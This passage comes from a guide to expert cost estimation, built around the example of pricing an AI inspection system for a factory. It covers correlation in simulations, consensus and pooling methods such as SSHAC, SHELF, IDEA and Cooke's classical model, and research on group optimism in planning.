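The hourly cost is an even simpler case. The five labour terms add up to 4,300 hours. Suppose the $100 rate has a standard deviation of $15, meaning the true rate is typically about $15 away. If the true rate is $115, it is $115 in every step, and the total rises by $64,500. But if the simulation draws a new rate for each step, high draws for some steps, such as training, tend to offset low draws for others, such as monitoring. The standard deviation of the total is then only about $32,000, when it should be $64,500.

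When two inputs are unrelated, their standard deviations combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle, so 3 and 4 make 5. If the inputs always move together, the standard deviations simply add up, making 7. Peters (2025), in *Hidden Triangles of Uncertainty Analysis*, sets out the formulas for both cases because estimators can easily run simulation software without understanding what it calculates.

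Smart (2014), writing at the US Missile Defense Agency, warns in *Robust Default Correlation for Cost Risk Analysis* that a cost model without correlation treats all risks as independent and so significantly understates the total risk. The correlation between any two parts is hard to know, so Smart proposes a default value.

More detail in the diagram can make the problem worse. Koellner (2023), in *Spread Thin Managing CV*, looks for modelling choices that make a total's range unrealistically narrow. For example, suppose a step has a standard deviation of 30% of its cost and is split into nine equal parts, each also uncertain by 30%. If the simulation treats the parts as unrelated, the step's uncertainty falls to 10%, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

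The experts can account for much of this in the workshop by asking what could make several steps expensive at once. For the inspection system, the answers might be the hourly cost, the shininess of the part and the quality manager's strictness. Each becomes a single input that the simulation draws once per run and uses in every step it affects.

The fusion working group instead builds its ranges by multiplying each baseline cost by three uncertain factors (the price of materials, the maturity of the technology and the rate at which costs fall with repetition) and running a simulation. A laboratory concept automatically gets a wider range than a commercial product. This method is quick and applies the same rule to every design, but it can't include what an engineer knows about a particular awkward part. It also matters whether the simulation draws one steel price for the whole plant or a new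 one for each component, for the same reason as with the hourly cost.

### Where FLARE's numbers came from

The FLARE case study is closer to the factory's problem than a fusion plant is, because it estimates the cost of both an AI system and the work around it. Idoko and colleagues also built their model without group agreement. They adapted the steps of the stroke pathway from a published diagram, and a radiologist at a Calgary hospital supplied the minimum, most likely and maximum times. They took wages mostly from a government job site.

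The cost of developing the AI was estimated by multiplying the cost of staff time per scan by the number of scans, 835 for training and 344 for testing. This gives about 29,800 Canadian dollars, with a range of 23,200 to 36,500. That range is too narrow to believe. The estimate leaves out computing, which the developers did on their own machines, a review step for which the source study gave no usable times, and the cost of returning to an earlier step. At the study's wage for a machine-learning engineer, the total would pay for about 17 weeks of work.

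Idoko and colleagues' main conclusion is that the system pays for itself at about 3,992 patients a year. The AI is expected to save $54.65 per patient and costs $218,166 in its first year. They put the break-even point between 3,871 and 4,114 patients, but they vary only the cost of the AI and keep the saving fixed. Their own low and high figures imply a saving of about $25 or $98 per patient, so the break-even point could be anywhere from about 2,200 to 8,700 patients. They compare it to 5,000 patients a year, which is the number of strokes in the whole province of Alberta, so a single hospital would probably never treat enough patients to break even.

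Idoko and colleagues say they aimed to demonstrate a method rather than produce exact costs, and that they have not checked the results against real accounts. The demonstration is useful because every figure can be challenged in this way. A second workshop with a radiologist, an engineer and someone from the hospital's finance office might have raised several of these points in an afternoon.

### Parts or the whole?

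Evidence is mixed on whether adding up estimates for each step works better than estimating the total directly. Most of it comes from software projects, where researchers can compare estimated hours with the hours people later worked.

In *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen paid a large IT consultancy to provide seven teams, each with a project manager and one or two developers. Each team estimated two real projects it knew nothing about, one as a whole and the other by adding up estimates for its activities. The projects had taken 1,340 and 766 hours.

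| | Average error, adding up activities | Average error, estimating the whole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project of 1,340 hours | 23% | 45% |
| Project of 766 hours | 31% | 55% |

Two of the teams that estimated a whole project came within 12%, and only those two could recall a similar project and how long it had taken. The others spent much of their time looking for one and then more or less guessed. Nobody at the factory has built a system like this one, which is a reason to estimate it by adding up the steps.

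The study was small, and its setup favored adding up activities. Teams had about 90 minutes for that method and 60 for estimating the whole, and most participants were used to working with activities. Adding up activities did not reduce overconfidence. With either method, the teams' ranges contained the true figure 43% of the time, although the teams had on average put the chance at 86%.

In the recorded discussions, teams that worked through the activities spent 49% of their talk on understanding the project, compared with 31% for the others. They took less care in estimating hours. In one case a project leader proposed 40 hours for a set of eight screens, a developer thought each screen would need a day or two, and they settled on 100 hours without mentioning any earlier project. Programming took up more than twice as much of the discussion as analysis, design and all other activities together.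 The factory's experts might likewise argue about training the model and accept the installation estimate with little discussion, even though installation takes more hours.

Other studies are less favourable to splitting up an estimate. Jørgensen, in *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, cites two experiments by Connolly and Dean in which splitting up the task improved accuracy in only one. In a study by Moløkken, professionals who added up activities were more over-optimistic than those who started from the whole, perhaps because it is easy to forget an activity. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed two published studies in which people estimated a quantity by multiplying its parts. This improved accuracy for nine problems with extreme and uncertain values, but not for six others. The cost of a system that no one has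 built is similarly uncertain, so splitting should help most with this kind of estimate.

A formula also doesn't remove judgement from the estimate, because people supply many of its inputs. If those inputs are too optimistic, so is the total. Jørgensen (2007), in *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort*, found that experts' estimates were on average more accurate than formal models' in ten of 16 studies. The models did worse when they hadn't been fitted to the organisation using them, or when the experts knew something important that the model left out. In four studies that combined judgement with a model, the combination was about as accurate as the best single method.

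Jørgensen's review recommends estimating both ways separately, so that one figure doesn't pull the other towards it. One of the seven teams shows the danger, because its two members mentioned a gut feeling of more than 2,000 hours before adding up the activities of the 766-hour project. They ended at 1,168 hours, which both still thought was too low.

Paired workshops already provide the separate estimate, because each expert writes down a private total before the first meeting. The organisers should keep those totals hidden until the group has a result from the formula, then compare them with it. In the factory example, the model gives $500,000, which is below the machine-learning engineer's entire private range of $600,000 to $2 million and half the engineer's best guess of $1 million.

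Part of the gap may be lost production. The written definition includes it, but the formula has no term for it. The production engineer adds one and sets it to zero as long as the installation fits into planned stops. If a stopped line costs $5,000 an hour, a 40-hour overrun would add $200,000.

The rest of the difference may depend on who does the work. The IBM engineers on the forecasting project cost $40,000 a month each, or about $230 an hour. If outside engineers did all 2,800 hours of the build at that rate, their work would cost about $646,000 and the total would be $866,000. The machine-learning engineer may have assumed a contractor would do the build, while the others assumed the plant's own staff would. The group should ask her before anyone averages the two figures, because the average, $750,000, would not be the cost of either plan.

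## Combining numbers on which the experts still disagree

Some disagreements remain after the group has checked that everyone is pricing the same plan. The cost model treated 900 hours for one pass of the installation step as an agreed figure, but suppose the experts had not agreed on it. The manufacturer has added a maintenance technician and an engineer from a rival vision firm, so the group now includes four people who know this step. They agree on what the step includes, but their ranges for the hours in one pass still differ.

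| Hours for one pass | 10th percentile | 50th | 90th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier | 450 | 600 | 900 |
| Rival firm's engineer | 600 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Maintenance technician | 650 | 900 | 1,400 |
| Production engineer | 900 | 1,300 | 2,500 |

The supplier's middle figure and the production engineer's differ by 700 hours. At $100 an hour and 1.11 expected passes, the difference comes to about $78,000 in a total of $500,000. If it were $5,000, the organisers could use any of the four figures without further discussion.

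### Three kinds of consensus

The group could agree in three ways. The four experts could come to hold the same belief, for instance that one pass takes 900 hours. They could keep their own beliefs but accept one range as a fair summary of all four. Or they could agree that a range represents what informed people in general believe, including installers who weren't at the workshop.

These distinctions come from earthquake research. Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) estimates how likely the ground at a given place is to shake harder than a given level. *Recommendations for PSHA* (1997) is guidance from the seven specialists of the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). The committee divides the first kind of consensus in two, depending on whether the experts agree on a single value or a probability distribution. It thinks either is nearly impossible to reach on a disputed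 scientific question, so it aims for the third kind.

The committee tried this in workshops on ground motion. After long discussion, the experts still disagreed about which single model they would use. But when they spread weights over all the models, their weights were very similar.

Other fields use the word "consensus" more loosely. Valerdi (2011), in *Convergence of Expert Opinion via the Wideband Delphi Method*, cites one Delphi study that defined it as 51% agreement and another that required 80%. If the manufacturer's report claims a consensus on 900 hours, it should specify which kind, because the production engineer may have accepted the figure while still expecting 1,300.

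### Two earthquake studies that disagreed

In the late 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each ran a large study of earthquake hazard in the eastern United States. For most sites, their mean estimates differed significantly but their medians differed much less. A later document from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adds that the experts within each study also differed significantly. Nobody understood the difference between the two studies at the time, and it caused some alarm because the results bore on the safety of nuclear plants. The studies' two sponsors and the US Department of Energy then set up the committee, which concluded that many of the pitfalls in such work are procedural rather than geological.

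One extreme answer can move a mean a long way without moving the median. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of a damaging earthquake at one in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at one in 100. The median is one in 100,000, but the mean is about one in 500, 200 times higher, almost entirely because of the fifth expert. SSHAC warns that equal weights can thus produce an answer that nobody regards as representative, including the expert who gave the extreme estimate.

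*Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998), the committee's summary of its work, describes an expert in a past study who was certain that the north-eastern United States would have earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives that opinion a fifth of the total weight. But if the expert concedes that only one specialist in a hundred would agree, a weight of one in a hundred represents the profession better. The organisers can set that weight by judging how common the opinion is, without deciding whether it is wrong.

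To find out how common each view is, the committee asks each expert for two estimates. After hearing the arguments for all the main models, the experts give their own estimate and range. They then estimate what the whole informed community would say if everyone in it had seen the same evidence. A person or small team called the technical facilitator/integrator runs the discussions and is responsible for the combined result.

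The committee still usually weights experts equally, provided they are equally credible and equally dependent on shared data. Long discussion helps meet the second condition because everyone ends up knowing the same studies. The committee also sees no reason to give an unusual expert less weight if doing so would hardly change the final answer.

All this is expensive, and the guidance reserves it for the questions that are most contentious and matter most to the result. It describes four levels of study. At the first, one analyst reads the literature, and at the second the analyst also talks to specialists. The third brings the specialists together, and only the fourth has a formal panel. A cost estimate can use the same scale. One organiser can settle the price of lamps by telephone, and the panel can spend its time on installation costs.

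A National Academies panel reviewed the guidance and concluded that its most important message was the value of choosing experts carefully and running their discussions skilfully.

The argument about outliers transfers less easily to a factory. Only a dozen employees may know the line, so nobody can poll a hundred experts. The production engineer is also unlike the expert on intensity XII earthquakes. Budnitz and colleagues define an outlier as an expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's and who can't support it with data or reasoning. An engineer who remembers the last two installations overrunning meets the first condition but not the second, and may be the only one of the four who is right.

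The committee also allows a different treatment of reasons, which it calls "weighing" instead of "weighting". Suppose the production engineer's high figures rest on a project in which vibration from a nearby press ruined the pictures, and the supplier replies that newer mountings prevent this. An integrator could decide that vibration probably won't affect a normal installation but might explain a very bad one. The integrator would use the engineer's view to set the top of the combined range and the others' views to set the middle, which no fixed set of weights can do. Weighing relies heavily on the integrator's judgement, however, and the committee prefers explicit numerical weights where feasible, partly because they let others compare the evaluations.

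### Averaging probabilities or averaging hours

There are two common formulas for combining ranges. The linear pool averages probabilities. If Fᵢ(x) is the chance that expert i gives to the job taking x hours or fewer, and the weights wᵢ add up to one, the combined chance is

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x)

Quantile averaging averages the hours. If Qᵢ(p) is the number of hours at expert i's percentile p, the combined figure at that percentile is

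Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + w₂Q₂(p) + … + wₙQₙ(p)

Quantile averaging with equal weights needs only the table of ranges. The four 10th percentiles average 650 hours, the medians 900, and the 90th percentiles 1,500.

The linear pool averages the experts' probabilities for the same number of hours, so it needs a full curve for each expert. A lognormal curve, which has a long upper tail, is a common choice for costs. Here each expert's curve is lognormal on either side of the median and passes through all three of that expert's figures. The production engineer puts the chance that one pass exceeds 2,500 hours at 10%. The technician's curve gives about 0.15%, the rival engineer's 0.02%, and the supplier's practically zero. The average of the four is about 2.5%.

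| | 10th percentile | 50th | 90th | Chance of more than 2,500 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantile averaging | 650 | 900 | 1,500 | 0.6% |
| Linear pool | about 545 | about 870 | about 1,610 | 2.5% |

The two methods give the same mean, about 1,010 hours, so a firm that budgets for the average can use either. The choice matters for the contingency, the extra money the firm holds in case the job goes badly.

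To simulate the linear pool, a computer picks one of the four experts at random in each run and then draws a number of hours from that person's range. A quarter of the runs use the production engineer's range, and a tenth of those exceed 2,500 hours. This one expert accounts for nearly all of the pool's 2.5% chance of exceeding 2,500 hours, much as in the earthquake example.

Quantile averaging takes the mean of the four experts' figures at each percentile. The production engineer's figure for a bad outcome is therefore always averaged with the supplier's lower one. The average reaches 2,500 hours only when the supplier's figure is about 1,340 and the production engineer's is about 4,730, and the engineer gives a figure that high only a 0.6% chance.

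The linear pool suits cases where experts make conflicting assumptions about the job and only one can be right. Suppose one expert estimates 500 to 600 hours because the cameras fit on the existing frame, and another estimates 1,500 to 1,600 because the plant will need a new frame. Quantile averaging gives 1,000 to 1,100 hours, which both experts think is wrong, while the linear pool keeps the two original ranges as separate possibilities.

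Quantile averaging suits experts who share the same understanding of a cost but estimate it with some error. Four installers who have done much the same job might give different middle figures because they remember different cases. Their disagreement reflects little about how variable the job is, so the linear pool would make the combined range too wide. With quantile averaging, the width of the combined range is the average of the individual widths, however far apart the experts are. If each expert is overconfident, the combined range is therefore likely to be too narrow as well.

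The production engineer and the supplier seem to have different accounts of the installation step, one with vibration and one without. That favours the linear pool for this step.

A third formula multiplies the experts' curves together. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, point out that this gives every expert a veto. If the supplier assigned zero probability to anything above 1,000 hours, the combined curve would too, whatever the other three experts believed.

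### Rounds of estimates, and why convergence is not accuracy

The Delphi method's anonymous rounds usually end in a median. With the figures above, that would be 850 hours if nobody moved.

In Wideband Delphi, which Barry Boehm described in 1981 for estimating software costs, the experts also talk to each other. They discuss the job, fill in their forms privately, and see a summary. They then discuss the points where their estimates vary most and fill in the forms again. Boehm found that the discussion made estimates more accurate, and later software research that Valerdi cites found the same.

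Valerdi tested whether three rounds of Wideband Delphi bring experts' estimates closer together. The 40 participants, mostly from aerospace and defence companies, had worked in software systems engineering for an average of 18 years. They estimated how strongly each of 14 factors, such as the team's experience or the quality of its tools, affects the cost of systems engineering. Valerdi measured the spread of the answers by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

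The spread fell for eight factors, stayed about the same for three and rose for three. It fell from 0.23 to 0.07 for the team's experience, mostly in the last round, but rose from 0.11 to 0.26 for tool support. Valerdi concludes that the results partly support the idea that three rounds produce convergence.

The result charts also mark a default value that participants received at the start of each round. Some of the convergence may therefore come from participants drifting towards that default, and the study's design can't separate this effect from persuasion. The study also didn't compare the final answers with actual project costs. In the method Valerdi describes, that comparison comes later, when the model's builders combine the experts' figures with records from past projects.

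A group's estimates can converge and become less accurate. The four median estimates for installation, 600, 800, 900 and 1,300 hours, have a mean of 900 and a coefficient of variation of 0.33. Suppose the supplier describes a smooth installation at another plant, and after two more rounds the medians are 700, 750, 800 and 850. The mean is now 775 and the coefficient of variation is 0.08. If the job then takes 1,300 hours, the error in the mean has grown from 400 hours to 525, even though the spread has shrunk by three-quarters.

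The first-round answers reflected the production engineer's knowledge, but the last-round answers do not. If the engineer had persuaded the supplier instead, the spread would have shrunk in the same way and the estimate would have improved. The organisers can't tell from the spread alone which of these happened. They have to read the experts' reasons or compare the answers with a known result.

### Discussing first, then agreeing or not

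Under the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which the Great Barrier Reef study used, experts don't have to agree. Each expert investigates the question and answers it privately. The group then sees everyone's answers without names and discusses them to clarify meanings and share evidence. Everyone estimates again in private, and the organisers average the second answers, usually percentile by percentile. The production engineer could listen to the supplier's story and keep the same estimate, which would still get a quarter of the weight in the average.

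In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the experts are asked to agree on a single range. They first practise on a toy problem and state their interests and their evidence. Each expert then privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles, which divide the probability into four equal parts. A facilitator fits a curve to each person's figures and shows the group all the curves to start the discussion. Once the group has chosen a curve, the facilitator tells them what it implies, such as a one in ten chance of more than 1,600 hours, and the group adjusts it.

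Experts who disagree can get stuck at the last stage, so the framework instead has them judge what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion and seeing all the evidence. The supplier can keep his own estimate of 600 hours and still accept that such an observer would take the vibration problem seriously. This is the second kind of consensus, in which experts accept a group figure without having to admit that they were wrong.

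The imaginary observer suits a factory better than the committee's imaginary community because it doesn't require the organisers to represent a profession. A persuasive speaker can still sway the group's idea of what the observer would think. If the group can't agree, the organisers can keep two or three separate ranges or pool them with a formula.

### Weighting experts by test questions

IDEA and most simple pools weight every expert equally. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions (also called seed questions), whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't.

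1. The organisers write the questions. They prefer ones in the experts' own field, and predictions over past events if the answers will arrive in time. For the factory, they might ask how many hours another plant's conveyor was stopped during its last refit.

2. The experts answer each question with a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bands, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

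3. The organisers score each expert's calibration. If p₁ to p₄ are those expected shares, s₁ to s₄ are the shares that the expert achieved and N is the number of questions, they calculate

   r = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

The calibration score is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. A standard chi-square table with three degrees of freedom gives its approximate value.

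4. They score information, which rises as the expert's ranges get narrower compared with a common background range.

5. Each weight is proportional to calibration × information, and experts below a calibration cut-off get zero. The organisers set the cut-off so that the combined result scores best on the test questions, then use the weights in a linear pool on the real question.

Calibration dominates the product. Suppose two experts give equally informative ranges on ten questions. The first expert's ranges contain eight of the true answers, with one below and one above. The second expert's contain six, with two below and two above. Their calibration scores are about 0.83 and 0.10, so the first expert gets 89% of the weight. That is a large difference in weight for two extra hits, because an expert whose ranges contain the truth 80% of the time would still get six or fewer hits out of ten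 about one time in eight.

Cooke (2016) explains in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* that searching for the weights that perform best on the test questions would give results that look haphazard and might have little to do with how well each expert did. Besides serving accuracy, the classical model's rule discourages experts from slanting their answers, because they maximise their expected score in the long run only by stating what they really believe. An expert with zero weight may still be a good one whose views a smaller group already covers.

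Cooke compares three ways of combining experts in 33 professional studies carried out since 2006. Performance weights did best in 26 of them, quantile averaging in four and an equally weighted linear pool in three. Quantile averages were about as informative as performance weights but often badly calibrated. In 18 of the 33 studies, a standard test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the quantile averages' probabilities were accurate. This is the best evidence here for preferring the linear pool when the cost of an overrun matters.

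The 26 wins are weaker evidence for performance weights, because the same test questions set the weights and scored the result. Cross-validation avoids this by using some questions to set the weights and the others to score them, but researchers disagree about what it shows. According to Williams and colleagues, Robert Clemen found that performance weights gave narrower but less well calibrated ranges than equal weights, while Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found the two about equally good.

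Cooke, who devised the model and so has a stake in it, replies that some critics' calculations are faulty. The discrepancies are large. For a study of space debris, Lin and Cheng report a combined score of 0.000006 for performance weights, while Cooke published 0.25. Lin and Cheng may have dropped some questions and experts, which could explain part of the difference. A team led by Justin Eggstaff checked its code against Cooke's software, tried every way of splitting the questions, and found that performance weights did better overall.

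Cooke also uses the Eggstaff code to recheck two cases from a paper by Franco Flandoli and colleagues, whose code he considers wrong. The score for performance weights falls from 0.093 to 0.072 in one case, still above the 0.046 for equal weights. In the other, about Mount Vesuvius, it falls from 0.377 to 0.231, below the 0.380 for equal weights. Two cases can't settle which weighting is better, but the second shows that performance weights can score lower than equal weights in a fair test.

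The practical obstacle is the number of test questions the method needs. Clemen thinks it probably needs more than ten. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argue that ten can't show whether somebody is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The factory's organisers would struggle to write even ten good questions about installing cameras, and each one takes up the experts' time.

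### Three neurologists, ten questions, two methods

Williams and colleagues used both the classical model and the Sheffield framework with the same three consultants, who were helping to plan a trial of a new test for motor neurone disease. Each consultant first privately answered ten questions about how often doctors diagnose the disease in various circumstances. The organisers knew the correct answers. The three then met and answered the same questions as a group under the Sheffield framework, with the anonymous private answers in front of them.

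To score the classical model fairly, the researchers left out one question at a time and set the weights using the other nine. They used three measures. The first is the squared distance between the median and the true value. The other two also reward ranges that put high probability near the true value.

| | Squared error (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
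| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| Sheffield framework | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

The Sheffield framework came first on two of the three measures and the classical model on the third. Equal weights did slightly worse than the best expert on squared error. Every method beat the best expert on the other two measures, and nobody could have known in advance who that would be.

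The comparison slightly favours the group because the Sheffield answers came second. The experts had already thought about each question once, and facilitators were there to explain it. On two questions where all three experts had guessed too high, the group got closer after reconsidering the period the question covered. A second private attempt might have led to some of the same improvement. With three experts and ten questions, the smaller differences in the table could also be due to chance.

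The classical model gave the first expert no weight and the other two 52% and 48%. The first expert had done badly on four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people instead of a percentage, possibly because the scale was unfamiliar. Without those questions, the first expert would have had the most weight, at 45%, and the other two would have had 26% and 29%.

The discussion also changed how the experts saw the trial. Two of them raised their estimates of the chance that the new test would detect the disease after the third explained how many types of the disease there are. After considering published data, the group settled on lower values for two other quantities than the individual ranges had suggested. No formula for combining the three private ranges could have taken those facts into account.

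For patients whom the current test would diagnose only after six months, pooling the experts' curves with equal weights made detection rates near 80% and near 100% likely and rates near 90% unlikely. No single expert would hold that view, though it fairly represents their disagreement. The Sheffield curves had one peak and were usually narrower. Williams and colleagues accept that the narrowness could reflect either shared knowledge or overconfidence.

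### Settling the installation hours

The procedures differ mainly in who decides on the final range and what the experts have to accept.

| Procedure | Where the final range comes from | What the experts have to accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi and Wideband Delphi | A summary of the last round | Nothing, though the rounds push them towards each other |
| IDEA | An average of the second private estimates | Nothing beyond the averaging rule |
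| Sheffield framework | A curve that the group chooses | That an impartial observer could hold it |
| Classical model | A pool weighted by test scores | That the test questions are a fair measure |
| SSHAC's panel | An integrator, usually with equal weights | That the range represents informed opinion |

For the factory, the Sheffield question is worth asking first, because the four experts are already in the room and their dispute is about vibration evidence that they can examine together. If they choose a range for the impartial observer, the organisers should compare it with the four ranges the experts gave privately. A curve that puts almost no probability on more than 2,000 hours would need a good explanation, because one person who knows the line thinks that outcome is quite possible.

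If the group can't agree, the organisers can use the linear pool with equal weights. Test scores from a handful of questions would be too erratic to justify unequal weights, and the result depends heavily on the weights. If the production engineer had half the weight, the chance of exceeding 2,500 hours would rise from 2.5% to about 5%. With no weight for the engineer, it would fall to about 0.06%, and the firm would hold almost nothing in reserve for an overrun that the engineer, who runs the line, thinks has a one in ten chance of happening.

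## How group estimates go wrong, and how to tell

Suppose the four people who know the installation step agree on 700 hours for one pass, though the production engineer had privately estimated 1,300. The engineer may have learned that newer mountings prevent the vibration, or may have grown tired of arguing with the supplier. The agreed figure would be the same either way, so the organisers need other records to tell which happened. Besides the private estimates they already have, they should record who mentions each figure first and what reasons people give, and ask for a second private estimate once the group has agreed.

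### Comparing private estimates before and after

Singh, Sinner and colleagues (2017), in *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, made this comparison for threats to two bays in New Zealand. Fourteen people who knew the bays scored, from 0 to 1, how badly risks such as commercial fishing would harm a benefit the bays provide, such as shellfish farming. Each gave a range and a best guess. At a workshop, facilitators showed anonymous summaries of the answers and asked people to defend their views. Everyone then scored the risks again in private. The best guesses had moved closer together, while the individual ranges had become wider.

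Singh and colleagues had described four possible outcomes and what each would suggest. The last column below adds another possible cause for each.

| Best guesses | Individual ranges | Singh and colleagues' interpretation | Another possible cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closer | Narrower | Groupthink | Someone produced a document that settled the matter |
| Further apart | Wider | The discussion shook people's confidence | People found that the question was ambiguous |
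| Further apart | Narrower | Like-minded subgroups hardened their positions | Each side is now pricing a different plan |
| Closer | Wider | People cleared up misunderstandings and challenged one another | People drifted to the middle and widened their ranges to cover everyone else's |

The study of the bays fits the last row of the table. Some of the convergence came from experts agreeing on what the terms meant. Many had first scored "agriculture" because farming adds sediment to the bays, and after the workshop they scored "sedimentation" instead. Singh and colleagues count the result in favour of group elicitation, but nobody knows the true scores, so the study can't show whether the estimates improved. A pattern in the factory's figures can't show that either, but it is a reason to read the notes.

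### Optimism about time and cost

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, even when people know that similar tasks took longer. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's. They thought about their plan for the task instead of their past experience, which they found reasons to treat as irrelevant. Software estimators are usually optimistic too. *Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects* (Moløkken-Østvold, 2004), a survey of Norwegian projects, found that 76% took more work than estimated and that the average overrun was 41%.

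Discussion could reduce this optimism, because somebody may remember the delays. It could also increase it, because people may not want to speak against a plan their colleagues like. Both effects have appeared in experiments.

*Collaborative planning and prediction* (Buehler, Messervey and Griffin, 2005) reports three studies in which people predicted, both alone and together, how long a group task would take, and then did the task. According to Jarrett (2005), in *Is your time always running out?*, two of the studies followed hundreds of business students through lengthy group projects. In the third, hundreds of people estimated how long their group would take to finish a puzzle, after learning how long other groups had needed. Predictions were too optimistic in all three studies, and group predictions made after discussion were more optimistic than individual ones. During discussion, people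 concentrated on things that would help them succeed, such as their team-mates' ability. Buehler and his co-authors suggest that forecasters may do better to collect individual forecasts and combine them without a discussion.

In *The planning fallacy and group predictions*, Messervey (2002) compared groups that discussed a task with groups that thought about it in silence. In the first experiment, people new to a puzzle overestimated the time they would need. In the second, Messervey gave participants earlier groups' times and offered money for finishing quickly. These participants underestimated the time, and discussion made them even more optimistic. The same happened with a take-home assignment. Because the second experiment changed the information and the money together, it is unclear which caused the shift from overestimating to underestimating. Messervey wrote this thesis under Buehler's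 supervision and then co-wrote the 2005 paper, so the two are not independent evidence.

Moløkken-Østvold and Magne Jørgensen found the opposite. They recruited 20 people from a Norwegian web-development company, five from each of four jobs: client manager, project manager, user analyst and programmer. Each person read a real customer's specification for putting a technical encyclopaedia online, and spent 45 to 60 minutes estimating the work alone. The researchers then formed five groups, each with one person from each job, and gave them about an hour to agree on an estimate. Afterwards, each person privately wrote down a new estimate. The company was then building the system, which eventually took 2,365 hours.

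| Group | Private estimates before | Their average | Agreed figure | Average private estimate afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 960 to 1,500 hours | 1,155 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| B | 585 to 1,820 | 1,274 | 1,500 | 1,475 |
| C | 220 to 1,850 | 908 | 1,550 | 1,193 |
| D | 547 to 914 | 685 | 1,339 | 1,100 |
| E | 900 to 2,286 | 1,418 | 2,251 | 2,250 |
| All | 220 to 2,286 | 1,088 | 1,548 | 1,424 |

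All 20 people's initial estimates were too low. Four of the five groups agreed on a figure above their members' average, and together the groups removed about a third of the shortfall. Group D's figure was higher than any of its members' private estimates, so averaging could not have produced it, and its members must have learned or reconsidered something. Five participants wrote that forgotten activities were the main reason their own figures had been lower than the group's, and some groups found activities that none of their members had listed.

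The evidence comes from five groups and one project. The experiment also did not include a comparison with silent thought, as Messervey's did, so some of the increase may have come from looking at the specification for a second hour.

The experiments differed in several ways that could explain the conflict.

| | Canadian students | Norwegian professionals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What they predicted | How long their own group would take | Hours of work for a crew that the company had not yet chosen |
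| Pressure to be quick | Money for finishing fast, in Messervey's second experiment | Instructions designed to keep company politics out |
| Who was in the group | Students working on the same task | One person from each of four jobs |
| Preparation | A private prediction, or none | Up to an hour of private estimating |
| What the discussion brought up | Reasons to expect success | Forgotten activities |

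No single experiment varied these factors one at a time. A study of planning poker suggests that the first difference, whose work people were predicting, can't be the whole explanation. In planning poker, each person picks a card showing their estimate, everyone reveals their cards together, the people with the highest and lowest estimates explain theirs, and the group repeats this until it agrees. *Combining Estimates With Planning Poker* (Moløkken-Østvold and Haugen, 2007) describes a live software project that used the technique for half of its tasks, with estimators who were probably predicting their own team's work. The agreed estimates were less optimistic and more accurate than averages of the same people's individual estimates. But experts working alone estimated the other half of the tasks about as accurately, so the benefit of the extra meetings is unclear.

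Chuniversiteit, a website that summarises software research, attributes the fall in optimism during planning poker mainly to new information, and partly to pressure from senior colleagues and a wish to agree. That fits the forgotten activities in the Norwegian experiment. A puzzle has few activities to forget, so discussing one can do little except change people's confidence. But the business students' projects had several stages, and discussion still made their predictions more optimistic, so a complicated task is not enough for discussion to reduce optimism. The group probably also needs members who know different parts of the work, and a reason to talk about those parts instead of the team's chances.

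### Whether drawing the diagram first helps

Paired workshops meet both conditions, since the experts come from different jobs and spend the whole first meeting on the steps of the process. The experiments above therefore suggest that drawing a process diagram should make the final estimate less optimistic, but nobody seems to have compared groups that draw one before estimating with similar groups that don't.

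There is some evidence from tests on individuals that people give higher estimates when reminded of a task's components. People who had to format a document to match a printed version predicted that it would take about eight and a half minutes, while those first reminded of components such as italics and special characters predicted about 13. Among software projects, estimates made with a checklist of activities were on average 10% too low, compared with 38% for those made without one. Teams that use a checklist may be more careful in other ways too, so the checklist may explain only part of the difference.

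However, a process diagram is a plan, and Buehler, Griffin and Ross attribute the planning fallacy to people's focus on their plans. When people work out exactly when, where and how they will do something, they sometimes become more optimistic about when they will finish, because the plan leaves out interruptions. Moløkken-Østvold similarly found that adding up activities made professionals more optimistic.

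The diagram's benefit therefore probably depends on parts that an ordinary plan lacks. The arrows back to earlier steps show what can go wrong, and walking through a past project brings in experience. If the organisers run out of time in the first workshop, these are the worst parts to drop. They could also ask the experts to list the steps from last to first. In *Backward planning*, people who planned backwards predicted longer times than people who planned forwards.

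The sign of group optimism in the records is an agreed figure below the average private estimate when nobody has removed a step or produced new evidence. If most of the private totals exceed the model's $500,000, as the machine-learning engineer's does, the organisers should look for costs missing from the formula. They can also count how many remarks in the notes concern obstacles and how many concern reasons the work will go well.

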